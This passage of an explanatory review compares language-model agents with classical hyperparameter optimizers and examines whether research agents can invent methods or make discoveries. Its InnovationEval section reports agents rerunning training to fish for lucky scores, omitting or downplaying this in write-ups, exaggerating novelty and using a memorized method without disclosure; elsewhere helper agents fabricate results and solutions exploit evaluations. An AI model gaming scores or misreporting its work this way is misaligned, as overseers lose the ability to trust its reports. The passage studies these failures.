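The classical methods beat the language-model agents on the fixed list of settings. With the larger Qwen model, the agent restricted to the list averaged 0.9904 bits per byte, while TPE averaged 0.9755 over eight runs that the researchers measured later. The difference is about half of what Karpathy's agent gained in its whole overnight session. When the Qwen agent could edit the code freely, it reached 0.9814. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did no better at 0.9826. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the classical methods but did not match them on the runs available in March.

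Ferreira and colleagues concluded that avoiding out-of-memory failures mattered more than trying diverse settings. A trial runs out of memory when its model or batch needs more than the graphics processor has. This was a particular risk here because the language model proposing the settings used part of the same processor's memory. With the 0.8-billion-parameter model, about 60% of LLAMBO's trials ran out of memory, compared with 16% for the list-restricted agent.

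LLAMBO still scored better than the agent, with 0.9873 and 0.9894 in its two versions against 0.9908 (lower is better). The agent's guesses covered only about an eighth as much of each setting's range as LLAMBO's and barely changed from one trial to the next, so a search can be too narrow even when few of its trials crash.

The researchers also observed that language models had trouble tracking the state of the search across trials, such as where the good settings lay and how widely to search next. CMA-ES stores this information in *m*, σ and *C*, and Centaur passes it to the language model.

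### Centaur

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes every trial, and a language model may replace the proposal on about 30% of them. The model receives CMA-ES's mean (*m*), step size (σ) and covariance matrix (*C*), along with the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The 27-billion-parameter model replaced every proposal it received, and the smaller model replaced 95%.

In one run, CMA-ES proposed full attention in every layer, a device batch size of 61 and a total batch size of 133,143 tokens. The language model switched to short attention windows, which need less memory, and rounded the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The trial set a new best score for that run.

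Centaur averaged 0.9763 with the larger Qwen model and 0.9766 with the 0.8-billion-parameter one. In March, even the smaller version beat every classical and purely language-model method. In the run just described, 88 of the 275 trials came from the language model, and 6 of these (7%) set new best scores, compared with 18 of the 187 trials (10%) left to CMA-ES. The language model may have helped by making results more consistent, since the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.0036 with CMA-ES alone to 0.0005 with Centaur, though both figures are rough estimates from only three runs.

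Giving the language model more control eventually made the results worse. When the 27-billion-parameter model could replace 80% of the proposals, the average worsened to 0.9902, but this average is from only two runs.

### More runs and newer models

In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues published an update with more seeds and two more Claude models, and acknowledged that three runs per method had been thin evidence. The table gives the average best score for each combination, based on eight runs for Centaur with Opus 4.6 and five for each of the others.

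| Method | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing 14 settings | 0.9757 | 0.9752 | 0.9764 |
| Agent editing the code | 0.9753 | 0.9790 | 0.9800 |
| Centaur | 0.9738 | 0.9764 | 0.9780 |

TPE's 0.9755 is now level with the best agents, so classical methods' clear win in March applied largely to Qwen models. The small-model Centaur no longer has a demonstrated lead either, because its published average of 0.9766 is slightly worse than TPE's.

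Centaur with Opus 4.6 has the best score. A one-sided test against TPE gives *p* = 0.055, which the researchers treat as significant although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. They tested nine combinations, and if those tests were independent and none of the combinations were really better than TPE, at least one would produce a *p*-value this low about 40% of the time. Neither of the other two Claude models reproduced the advantage.

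In an outside test, Centaur finished behind Ax, a standard Bayesian optimizer, on all 11 problems, which included artificial functions, simulated chemical reactions and neural-network tuning. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) ran Centaur with Claude Opus 4.8 and reported the results in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*. On one of the neural-network problems, Centaur's median distance from the optimum was 15.6, compared with 3.0 for Ax and 12.5 for guesses spread evenly over the search space. They suggest that Centaur adapts too slowly because it begins with CMA-ES alone and then calls the language model at a fixed rate. They were promoting a rival system, but the losses are too large and consistent for Centaur's success on autoresearch to be taken as general.

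### How the rules of a comparison favour one side

Agents do better than conventional search algorithms in most of the newer benchmarks. The most recent, *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, October 2026), tested agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with tools for writing and running code. They beat the best numerical optimizer in four of five domains, losing only at database tuning. In hyperparameter tuning, they scored 0.554, compared with 0.432 for the strongest classical method and 0.344 for TPE. On a single tuning task with newer models, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.617 and the classical reference 0.585, but three of the seven language models scored below the reference.

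All the methods started from the same observations and had the same number of evaluations, but the scoring favors a fast start because 70% of the score depends on the best result so far, averaged over the whole search. Agents start fast partly because they can use the names of the settings. When Chen and colleagues hid the names and the task description, the agents' average on six tasks fell from 0.595 to 0.465.

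In *AgentHPOBench*, Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave each method only five trials on each of 30 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and TPE −0.113, on a scale where 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 matches the published result. This is a weak test of search, because the score comes from the fifth trial even if an earlier one was better. For random search, the fifth trial is one more random guess. By default in Optuna, a widely used package, TPE chooses its first ten trials at random, so with that default it would never have used its model of good and bad settings. The result does show that agents can make sensible changes with very few trials.

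An agent can also seem to start fast because of choices made by the people who set up the search. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, studied a system in which Claude Haiku suggests settings for models of tabular data. The system's first result, 88.7% accuracy, was well ahead of every classical method, but it came from a default configuration that the system tested before calling Claude. Claude's suggestions then added 0.40 points in validation and nothing on held-out data. Random search starting from the same default was 0.20 points behind the system after two evaluations and 0.37 points ahead after 12.

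That control requires few resources, and any loop that tunes settings could include it. The aerospace loop in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) at least runs a random search for comparison with each agent campaign.

### What a fixed list leaves out

Defenders of agents object that these comparisons mostly exclude the freedom to edit code, which they see as the purpose of agents and which Karpathy stressed at the launch of autoresearch. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) draws the same contrast with classical methods. The idea predates autoresearch. In 2023, *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* proposed treating the model's code as another hyperparameter.

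*Large Discovery Models* (2026) states the point formally. Let *R* be the quality of a design, *x*\* the best possible design, *A* the set of designs the search can currently reach and *x* the design it tries. Then

*R*(*x*\*) − *R*(*x*) = [*R*(*x*\*) − max over *A* of *R*] + [max over *A* of *R* − *R*(*x*)].

The first bracketed term is the loss from using a search space that lacks the best design, and the second is the loss from searching that space badly. TPE can reduce only the second, while code edits such as the z-loss that Ning and colleagues logged reduce the first.

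A larger space is also harder to search, and in the autoresearch comparison this difficulty seems to have outweighed the benefit. Opus 4.7 did 0.0038 bits per byte worse with free access to the code than with the list, a difference of more than two standard errors. Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar difference, and Opus 4.6 did equally well with either.

But the code-editing agents were poorly placed to invent new methods, because they had no tools and could not look up papers, and the two newer Claude models ran with extended thinking switched off. The comparison therefore supports TPE as a good choice for tuning a known recipe over a day, but it doesn't settle what an agent with access to the literature could do in several weeks.

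### Explaining the next step

People overseeing a search may want to know why it tried a particular thing. CMA-ES chooses each proposal using a stated rule and some numbers, including roughly a hundred for the shape of the cloud when there are 14 settings. Anyone who has *m*, σ, *C* and the state of the random-number generator can compute the next proposal and check it against the log. This explanation is complete, but it gives no machine-learning reason why a batch of 61 would be a good idea, because CMA-ES does not use such reasons.

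An agent gives a reason in English, which is easier to read than the output of a conventional search algorithm, but that reason may not be what produced the choice. In the training method in *Large Discovery Models*, for example, candidate experiments are first ranked by a numerical score, and the method can then add a written rationale for each one it retains. The rationale may be sensible, but it is added after the experiments have been selected by score.

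Brunzema and colleagues built an agent called Sara that directs a Bayesian optimizer and may accept, adjust or override its suggestions. They instruct Sara to state, before each evaluation, what it believes and what it aims to learn. They present these statements as an aid to later auditing, but the statements help only if the beliefs in them guide Sara's choices.

Written reasoning can still reveal things that scores would not. The researchers had disguised their standard test functions by renaming the variables and moving the optimum. When they took away the optimizer's suggestions and predictions, the agent's text showed that it had recognized some of the functions and was exploiting what it knew. They saw no such statements when it had the full optimizer. In those runs, the agent may not have recognized the functions, or it may have recognized them without writing it down. The text alone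 can't show which.

Changing what an agent sees is a more reliable way to test what influences its choices than reading its stated reasons. Scores dropped when Chen and colleagues hid the names, which shows that the names influenced the agents' choices, whatever reasons the agents gave. But such experiments describe average behaviour and do not explain individual trials. An outsider also can't easily replay a trial, because repeated runs of an agent on the same problem generally take different paths.

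The records are also harder to share. Ferreira and colleagues removed about 12 gigabytes of raw language-model logs from their public repository to keep future models from learning the answers from them, and now share the logs on request.

A fixed list of settings also makes the search easier to control, because an optimizer that can only set 14 numbers cannot rewrite the evaluator. It will still exploit a badly chosen score as readily as an agent would if those settings allow it.

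Hybrids let people inspect part of the process. A Centaur log can show the CMA-ES proposal next to the language model's replacement, so a reader can see what the model changed, though not why. Sara's commands to its optimizer also show which predictions it requested and when it narrowed the search.

Chen and colleagues also tried letting an agent begin the search and then handing over to TuRBO, a classical optimizer that concentrates on a promising region. This scored 0.570, nearly the same as the 0.569 for using the agent throughout, while TuRBO alone scored 0.475. When a search is over numerical settings, handing over in this way could therefore give people a rule they can check for the later trials, with little or no loss in performance. Handing over is harder when the search is over code edits, since Brunzema and colleagues note that their optimizer does not yet have a good way to represent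 how similar two edits are.

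## Tests against research the agents had not seen

An agent that tunes settings as well as CMA-ES may still be unable to invent a method. Published research is a poor test of whether an agent can invent one, because a language model's training data may contain the answer. In 2026, several groups instead gave agents questions that people had already answered and kept the answers hidden from them.

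### How the tests hid the answer

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) started with 1,387 papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025 and chose five that had probably appeared too late to be in the models' training data. They deleted each paper's new method from its code and left the data, the scoring scripts and the baselines, which are the older methods that the new one had beaten. An agent then had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor to beat the baselines itself. To check the set-up, the researchers put the deleted methods back and got close to the published scores.

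The main agent, running on GPT-5, made three attempts at each of five tasks. It beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. That run also beat the deleted method, which came from a paper on explaining time-series models that was a Spotlight at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, hid a single method and allowed a far larger budget. Its test, InnovationEval, concerned post-training, the further training that a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. As Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, explain, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, more than the Dublin agent used in ten weeks, and no internet access. The yardstick was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human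 researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents did not have to rediscover SDPO, since any new method with a similar gain would have counted. The result is a share of the human gain:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

Sol's share was 15%, counting only legitimate gains and comparing scores at similar running times. A more generous reading gives 35%, but that includes gains from reruns that Epoch AI ruled out and does not account for how much Sol's method slowed training. Owen's full report (2026), also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, puts Fable 5's share at 2%, effectively no improvement.

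This measure is stricter than the one in *ResearchGym*, which divides the agent's score by the human score. If the baseline scores 80, the human method 84 and the agent 81, the agent achieves 96% of the human score but only 25% of the human gain over the baseline.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took one research question from each of two papers that were not yet public, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, further credit for graphics processors and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote each submission then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

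One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled through changes to its parameters. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data, such as TabPFN, becomes less accurate on new data. The authors gave the personality paper a 2 ("Reject") and the detector paper a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6.

Epoch AI also tested models on tasks from its own work, using a human standard for comparison instead of a hidden paper. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%.

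An agent can do badly in such tests because it has no new idea, because it can't make a good idea work, or because it misjudges its results and so keeps the wrong idea or drops the right one. Each cause would need quite a different remedy, and the scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

### Whether the agents had new ideas

In the shadow evaluations, the human authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, interesting and similar to their own early approaches. The agents struggled after those hypotheses failed. David Africa, an author of the personality paper, observed that the agent's ideas "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had about 110 hours left before the original deadline.

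Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a lack of creative problem solving, though some of them attribute it to faulty reasoning or to fixation on an early belief. A fresh start might help an agent fixated on an early belief, as it did in the experiments by Cai and colleagues, but it would not help an agent with no further ideas. The shadow agents could have started helpers with no memory of the failed approaches, but they rarely used them to begin again.

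In InnovationEval, Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. In November, Hong found much the same with newer models, which reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts on Epoch AI's research tasks.

Other evidence suggests that agents can produce unusual ideas but seldom produce good ones. *InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 engineering and scientific tasks, gives separate scores for how much a solution improves on the best known one and how much its method differs from earlier approaches. Some agents produced novel approaches, but these were too fragile to improve results much.

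The winning run in *ResearchGym* shows that an agent can occasionally outperform a well-regarded human method it has not seen, though the agent's method may still have combined known techniques.

### Whether they could make an idea work

The shadow agents did all the routine engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, sent drafts to outside reviewing tools and compiled finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the detector agent found and fixed the fault. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

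Earlier agents did worse at this. In *ResearchGym*, the GPT-5 agent produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute this partly to trouble coordinating parallel experiments and limits on how much text the model could hold. The two tests are too different to compare directly, partly because one *ResearchGym* task allowed $10 for model calls, while the shadow evaluations allowed $3,000.

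Getting experiments to run is easier than reproducing a research method's reported performance. While Epoch AI was finishing InnovationEval, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and both models showed signs of having memorized details of the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score in the test by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but did not mention in its write-up that its method came from existing work. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several negative experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of the three models matched the paper's score.

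Some of the 85% that Sol missed is probably due to weak execution rather than a lack of inventiveness, since agents that already had the right idea also fell short. It would be better to compare Sol's score with what Sol could achieve when given the paper.

Fable 5.1's attempt also shows how execution and judgement can be confused. A method can fail in its first experiments because it is bad or because the implementation has a mistake. Here the agent had good reason to think the method worked, but it still took the negative results as a reason to stop.

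### Whether they could judge their results

The team behind the shadow evaluations spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. They identified five recurring failures:

- poor judgement of what makes research publishable
- uncreative responses to flaws in the research design
- failure to abandon dead ends
- poor awareness of time and money
- a gradual drift away from instructions

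The personality agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. It trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. Africa called this measure weak and potentially circular, because training on such text could raise the count without giving the model the trait in any broader sense.

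The detector agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original detector paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, though he agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work.

Its paper also proposed a simpler detector that used only the model's predictions. The detector beat two published methods on artificial data, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison was weak because the agent had rewritten one of the published methods even though the original code was public.

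Both agents had time and money left to improve their papers. The personality agent spent little more than a third of its budget for model calls, and the detector agent about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. When the team repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex, the agent made the opposite mistake and used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Both original agents also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected their papers without review.

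Such faults also appear in other models and set-ups. In *InnovatorBench*, Wu et al. (2026) observed impatience, poor resource management and too much reliance on template-like reasoning in older models, including Claude 4 and GPT-5.

Each agent could send its draft to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In their final reports, they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

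If AI reviewers can recognize bad research, developers could use them to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Hong gives another reason to doubt AI reviewers, which is that the models in Epoch AI's November test preferred their own output to better human work.

Agents can also mistake a fault in their own experiment for a discovery. In the October round of Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models and capped their answers at so short a length that 22% of the runs returned nothing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the agent then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code had run as written, so a check for crashes would have missed the problem.

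### Inflated results and borrowed methods

The two InnovationEval agents also reported results that overstated how well their methods worked. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores. Owen and Bye regard this as probable *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure.

The transcripts show that both agents recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Owen and Bye leave open how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

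Both write-ups also exaggerated the novelty of the work. They described the new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier methods, even when the agents' reasoning showed that the work built on those methods. No statement was directly false, so a reader would have needed the transcripts or new experiments to notice what was missing. People had to check every result, which cancels some of the time an autonomous agent saves.

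Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking of this kind. Their agents gave up attractive early claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case.

The models can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. In the repeated detector task, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The tasks may explain some of the difference. InnovationEval required a score above a baseline, so an agent without a working method had nothing to submit unless it beat the baseline by luck, whereas an agent in a shadow evaluation could write an honest paper about a failure. With so few runs, this is only a plausible explanation, but researchers could test it fairly easily by telling agents in InnovationEval that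 a well-documented negative result also counts.

### How much weight the tests can bear

The samples are very small. InnovationEval has one yardstick method. The shadow evaluations have two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots whose output the team thought too poor to send to the authors. *ResearchGym* had one success in 15 runs, which would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 32% if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because each task had three runs.

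A low success rate also matters less when results are easy to check. *ResearchGym* lists a budget of $10 to $20 per run, so 15 runs would use at most $300 of model calls, and a script could find the best one. That could be a good price for someone who needs only one better method. The same success rate would be impractical if an expert had to spend days on each paper, as in the shadow evaluations.

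The researchers also chose the human work for comparison after it had succeeded. SDPO worked, and the comparison leaves out any other methods people tried that failed. The two NeurIPS submissions took months and used far more computing time than the agents did. These tests measure whether one attempt by an agent can match a finished piece of good research, which many capable researchers would fail to do in six days. Finding out whether agents are worse than people would require giving people the same question, budget and deadline.

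Graders who have already answered a research question may prefer their own answer. Africa wrote in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, but added that he would not say so in a review. He and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and both co-authored the study. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, and they disclose this.

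These biases probably did not decide the outcome. The AI reviewers had never seen the human papers but still raised many of the same objections. One called the choice of personality traits "the friendliest possible case", and another pointed out that six failed statistics do not show that nothing can work. The page limit applied regardless of anyone's taste. Bias would matter much more for a borderline paper. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

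Fable 5's poor result in InnovationEval may also be due to restrictions on the model. Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because, they say, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research and development. If Epoch AI tested the limited version, the 2% result may understate what the underlying model could do.

All the models in the hidden-answer tests now have successors, and there is good evidence of rapid improvement on work with a clear score. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by an independent evaluation group in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. People directed this work, so the pilot provides little evidence of what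 the models would do alone.

In the image-classification contest in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, the agents did work alone. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved mostly by shortening the training schedule, while Fable 5 introduced new ideas. But Fable 5 made no progress in InnovationEval, which suggests that success in a well-studied contest doesn't easily carry over to a less familiar problem.

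Kirgis and colleagues support their pessimism with, among other evidence, an Epoch AI experiment in which Opus 4.8 and other models did not improve at a complex board game even after 30 attempts. That result is already out of date. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models improve substantially over ten games. However, a board game gives clear feedback, and the shadow agents had trouble mainly where feedback was hard to interpret.

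Epoch AI's tasks are closer to research, and the best average score on them rose from 65% in October to about 82% in November. That may understate the progress, because Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra had the month before. The findings that models reused old ideas and relied on first attempts also date from November, so the newest models still had these faults.

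The hidden-answer tests are hard to repeat on newer models. The SDPO paper is now in the training data of recent models, and the personality paper has since become public. Each generation of models must therefore be tested on new unpublished research, and a newer model may score higher only because its questions were easier.

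## Results presented as new discoveries

Several groups say that autonomous systems have discovered something new. Judging these claims requires some way to tell a new discovery from a combination of known techniques.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when an agent adds a known gate to a known layer. *Exploratory* creativity is the search for new possibilities within an accepted set of rules, as when an agent looks for the best network a menu allows. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. An agent would have to drop or replace an assumption behind the menu to do this.

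Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that no one has had before. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) applies this distinction to machine-learning agents. An agent's code is *P-creative* (psychologically creative) if it goes beyond what the agent already knew, and *H-creative* (historically creative) if it differs from every documented human solution to the task.

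A lot of admired human work is largely combinational. The Transformer of 2017 used attention, residual connections and layer normalization, all of which other researchers had already published. Its inventors changed the space mainly by dropping recurrence, the step-by-step processing that most language models then relied on. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss an agent's result simply because its parts are known. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) makes a related criticism, arguing that Boden's vocabulary makes it easy to classify AI output as "sophisticated search" and keep treating AI as a tool.

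### Testing a code change for novelty

A reviewer can put more specific questions to a code change:

- Does the same mechanism appear in earlier papers, code or contest entries, or in the agent's instructions?
- Does the gain disappear when someone removes the new part, over enough runs to rule out seed noise?
- Could a search over a list of options written beforehand have produced the change?
- Does it still help at another model size or on other data, with the same amount of computation?
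- Do other researchers build on it?

A change can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Ning and colleagues do not claim to have invented the Carnegie Mellon z-loss. It may pass the first test, but single runs are not enough to tell whether it passes the second.

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined novelty on a larger scale. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, worked on 36 engineering and research tasks. The researchers took each model's best of three solutions to each task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 classify the code changes using a fixed rubric. The largest group, 44%, stacked several established techniques. Sixteen solutions exploited the evaluation. After people reviewed every candidate for the "novel" label, only three solutions counted as novel.

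Even those three used familiar components. In one, Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the picture was moving and then correcting the errors. Li and colleagues attributed the novelty to an insight about the task that standard approaches do not suggest. Their manual review could catch ordinary work that Claude had labelled novel, but not novel work that Claude had put in another category. They also classified only the agents' solutions, so it is unclear how often human engineers' solutions to the same tasks would have been labelled novel.

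### Better answers to problems that people set

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has produced results that are unusually easy to confirm as new. A person gives it a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models rewrite the program, the evaluator scores each version, and the best versions go into a pool of starting points for later ones.

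Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that their system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. Anyone can check the new procedure by doing the algebra, so the claim does not depend on a reviewer's judgment. AlphaEvolve also cut the training time of Gemini, the model it uses, by about 1%.

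Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepted that some of this was impressive but doubted the importance of the mathematics. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he points out that repeating the 48-step method on large matrices takes time proportional to about *n*^2.79, while the best theoretical methods need only *n*^2.37. He also wanted to know more about the human contribution. Google DeepMind had described the 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the best known solution, but it had not described the more than 37 others or said how much time people had spent on either group.

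According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They repeatedly redefined what the system searched for, although they did not choose its proposals.

A more recent result illustrates this division of labour. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* lowered the upper bound on that exponent to 2.371177, an improvement similar in size to most of those made in the last 40 years. Mathematicians had already reduced the question to a hard optimization problem, and AlphaEvolve helped design a better algorithm for solving it, which is exploration in Boden's terms. According to the paper, larger improvements will probably need new mathematical ideas.

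### New architectures

In July 2025, a group in Shanghai made a much bolder claim for ASI-Arch, a system that designs neural networks. The original abstract, reproduced in the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo moment for model architecture discovery*, reported 106 innovative architectures and compared them to Move 37, a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. The current version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), has a plainer title and lists 105 architectures.

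The architectures use *linear attention*. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead stores earlier text in a memory of fixed size. People chose this field, the baseline (DeltaNet) and the scoring formula, and supplied about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers. Agents running on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 then tested 1,773 small models. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, so the first test was easy to pass. About 150 went on to a larger test, and the researchers trained five at 1.3 billion parameters.

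The best of the five improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, a strong human design. The table separates gains on benchmarks the search had used from gains on benchmarks it had not. The differences are calculated from the published averages.

| Design | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | −0.67 | −0.46 | −0.58 |
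| Mamba2 (human) | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |
| Average of the five ASI-Arch designs | +0.77 | +0.29 | +0.56 |

One reader in the LessWrong thread suspected that the winners "had good numbers due to random variation". The table gives that some support. Most of the best design's advantage disappears on the new benchmarks, and Gated DeltaNet, which people developed to improve on DeltaNet, does worse than DeltaNet.

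Luck is unlikely to explain the five designs' whole advantage, since all five also predicted Wikipedia text better than DeltaNet and Mamba2 did. Extra computation may explain more of it. The five designs processed 18 to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet during training. The comparison appears to hold the amount of text constant, but DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48% more text in the same computing time.

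The original abstract also announced a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of successful designs rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments. But if every experiment has the same chance of beating a fixed baseline, successes will rise in proportion to experiments even if the best design never improves.

The evidence that the designs are new is even weaker. ASI-Arch's novelty check compared each proposal only with the system's own earlier proposals, so it did not test whether a human had already published the idea. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origins of the design ideas, and it attributed 51.7% to human papers, 38.2% to the system's experiments and 10.1% to original thinking. Among the 105 successful designs, the share attributed to original thinking was only 6.6%. These designs relied mostly on gates and convolutions, both standard components.

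In October 2026, Liu, An and colleagues presented a stronger case in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They ran 16 agents on GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile of a different scientific discipline. The agents trained 63 designs in 80 rounds, starting from Gated DeltaNet-2, a more recent human design. Every design received the same total computation, so slower ones trained on less text.

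The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to Gated DeltaNet-2. The new memory stores context useful for every query and learns from each prediction error first. The original memory then learns from the remaining error. At 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 52.65% to 54.53%, and the design scored best in every category among the four designs that Liu and colleagues compared. Some margins were small. It scored 33.41% on retrieving facts from real documents, while the next best design scored 33.17%.

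The agents' records show where the design came from. One agent added the second memory, building on a published precedent. A later change updated the original memory first, which improved text prediction but weakened reasoning and retrieval. Another agent worked out from this result that the order should be reversed.

This is still mostly combination and exploration, but the order of updates may well be new, and the gain held in a fair comparison at a larger size. It is probably the best evidence so far that a machine-learning loop can produce a useful design beyond what its starting materials contained. However, a reviewing agent judged the novelty, and Liu and colleagues warn that their safeguards do not guarantee novelty. Two months is also too short to see whether others will adopt the design.

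### New papers

Other systems produce whole papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which picks an idea, runs the experiments and writes up the results. The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they saw were written by AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and would very probably have been accepted if the team had not withdrawn it as planned.

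The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If three papers each had a 70% chance, at least one would be accepted about 97% of the time, so one acceptance out of three is a modest result. The workshop was also about disappointing findings, and the accepted paper reported a negative result. Its acceptance does not show that its idea was new. People gave the system the workshop's theme, filtered its output at every stage and chose the three papers, but did not edit them.

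The AI Scientist checks novelty by searching a database of papers and discarding ideas that look too similar to existing work. Independent evaluators who tested an earlier version in 2025 found that it often labelled established concepts as new, including micro-batching, the practice of splitting a training batch into smaller pieces. In the same evaluation, 42% of the experiments failed because of coding errors. That version used models that are now old. At least one of the system's ideas was worthwhile, since *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that a human researcher later pursued it independently and published it. But the system had generated hundreds of papers in a week, so one such match is weak evidence about the rest.

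By September 2026 the results looked much stronger. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) started their system from 107 papers accepted at leading conferences. It beat the published method in 86 cases, taking about two and a half days and $3,765 each. The average gain was 25.2% and the median 7.7%, so a few very large gains pull up the average. The system ran mainly on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8.

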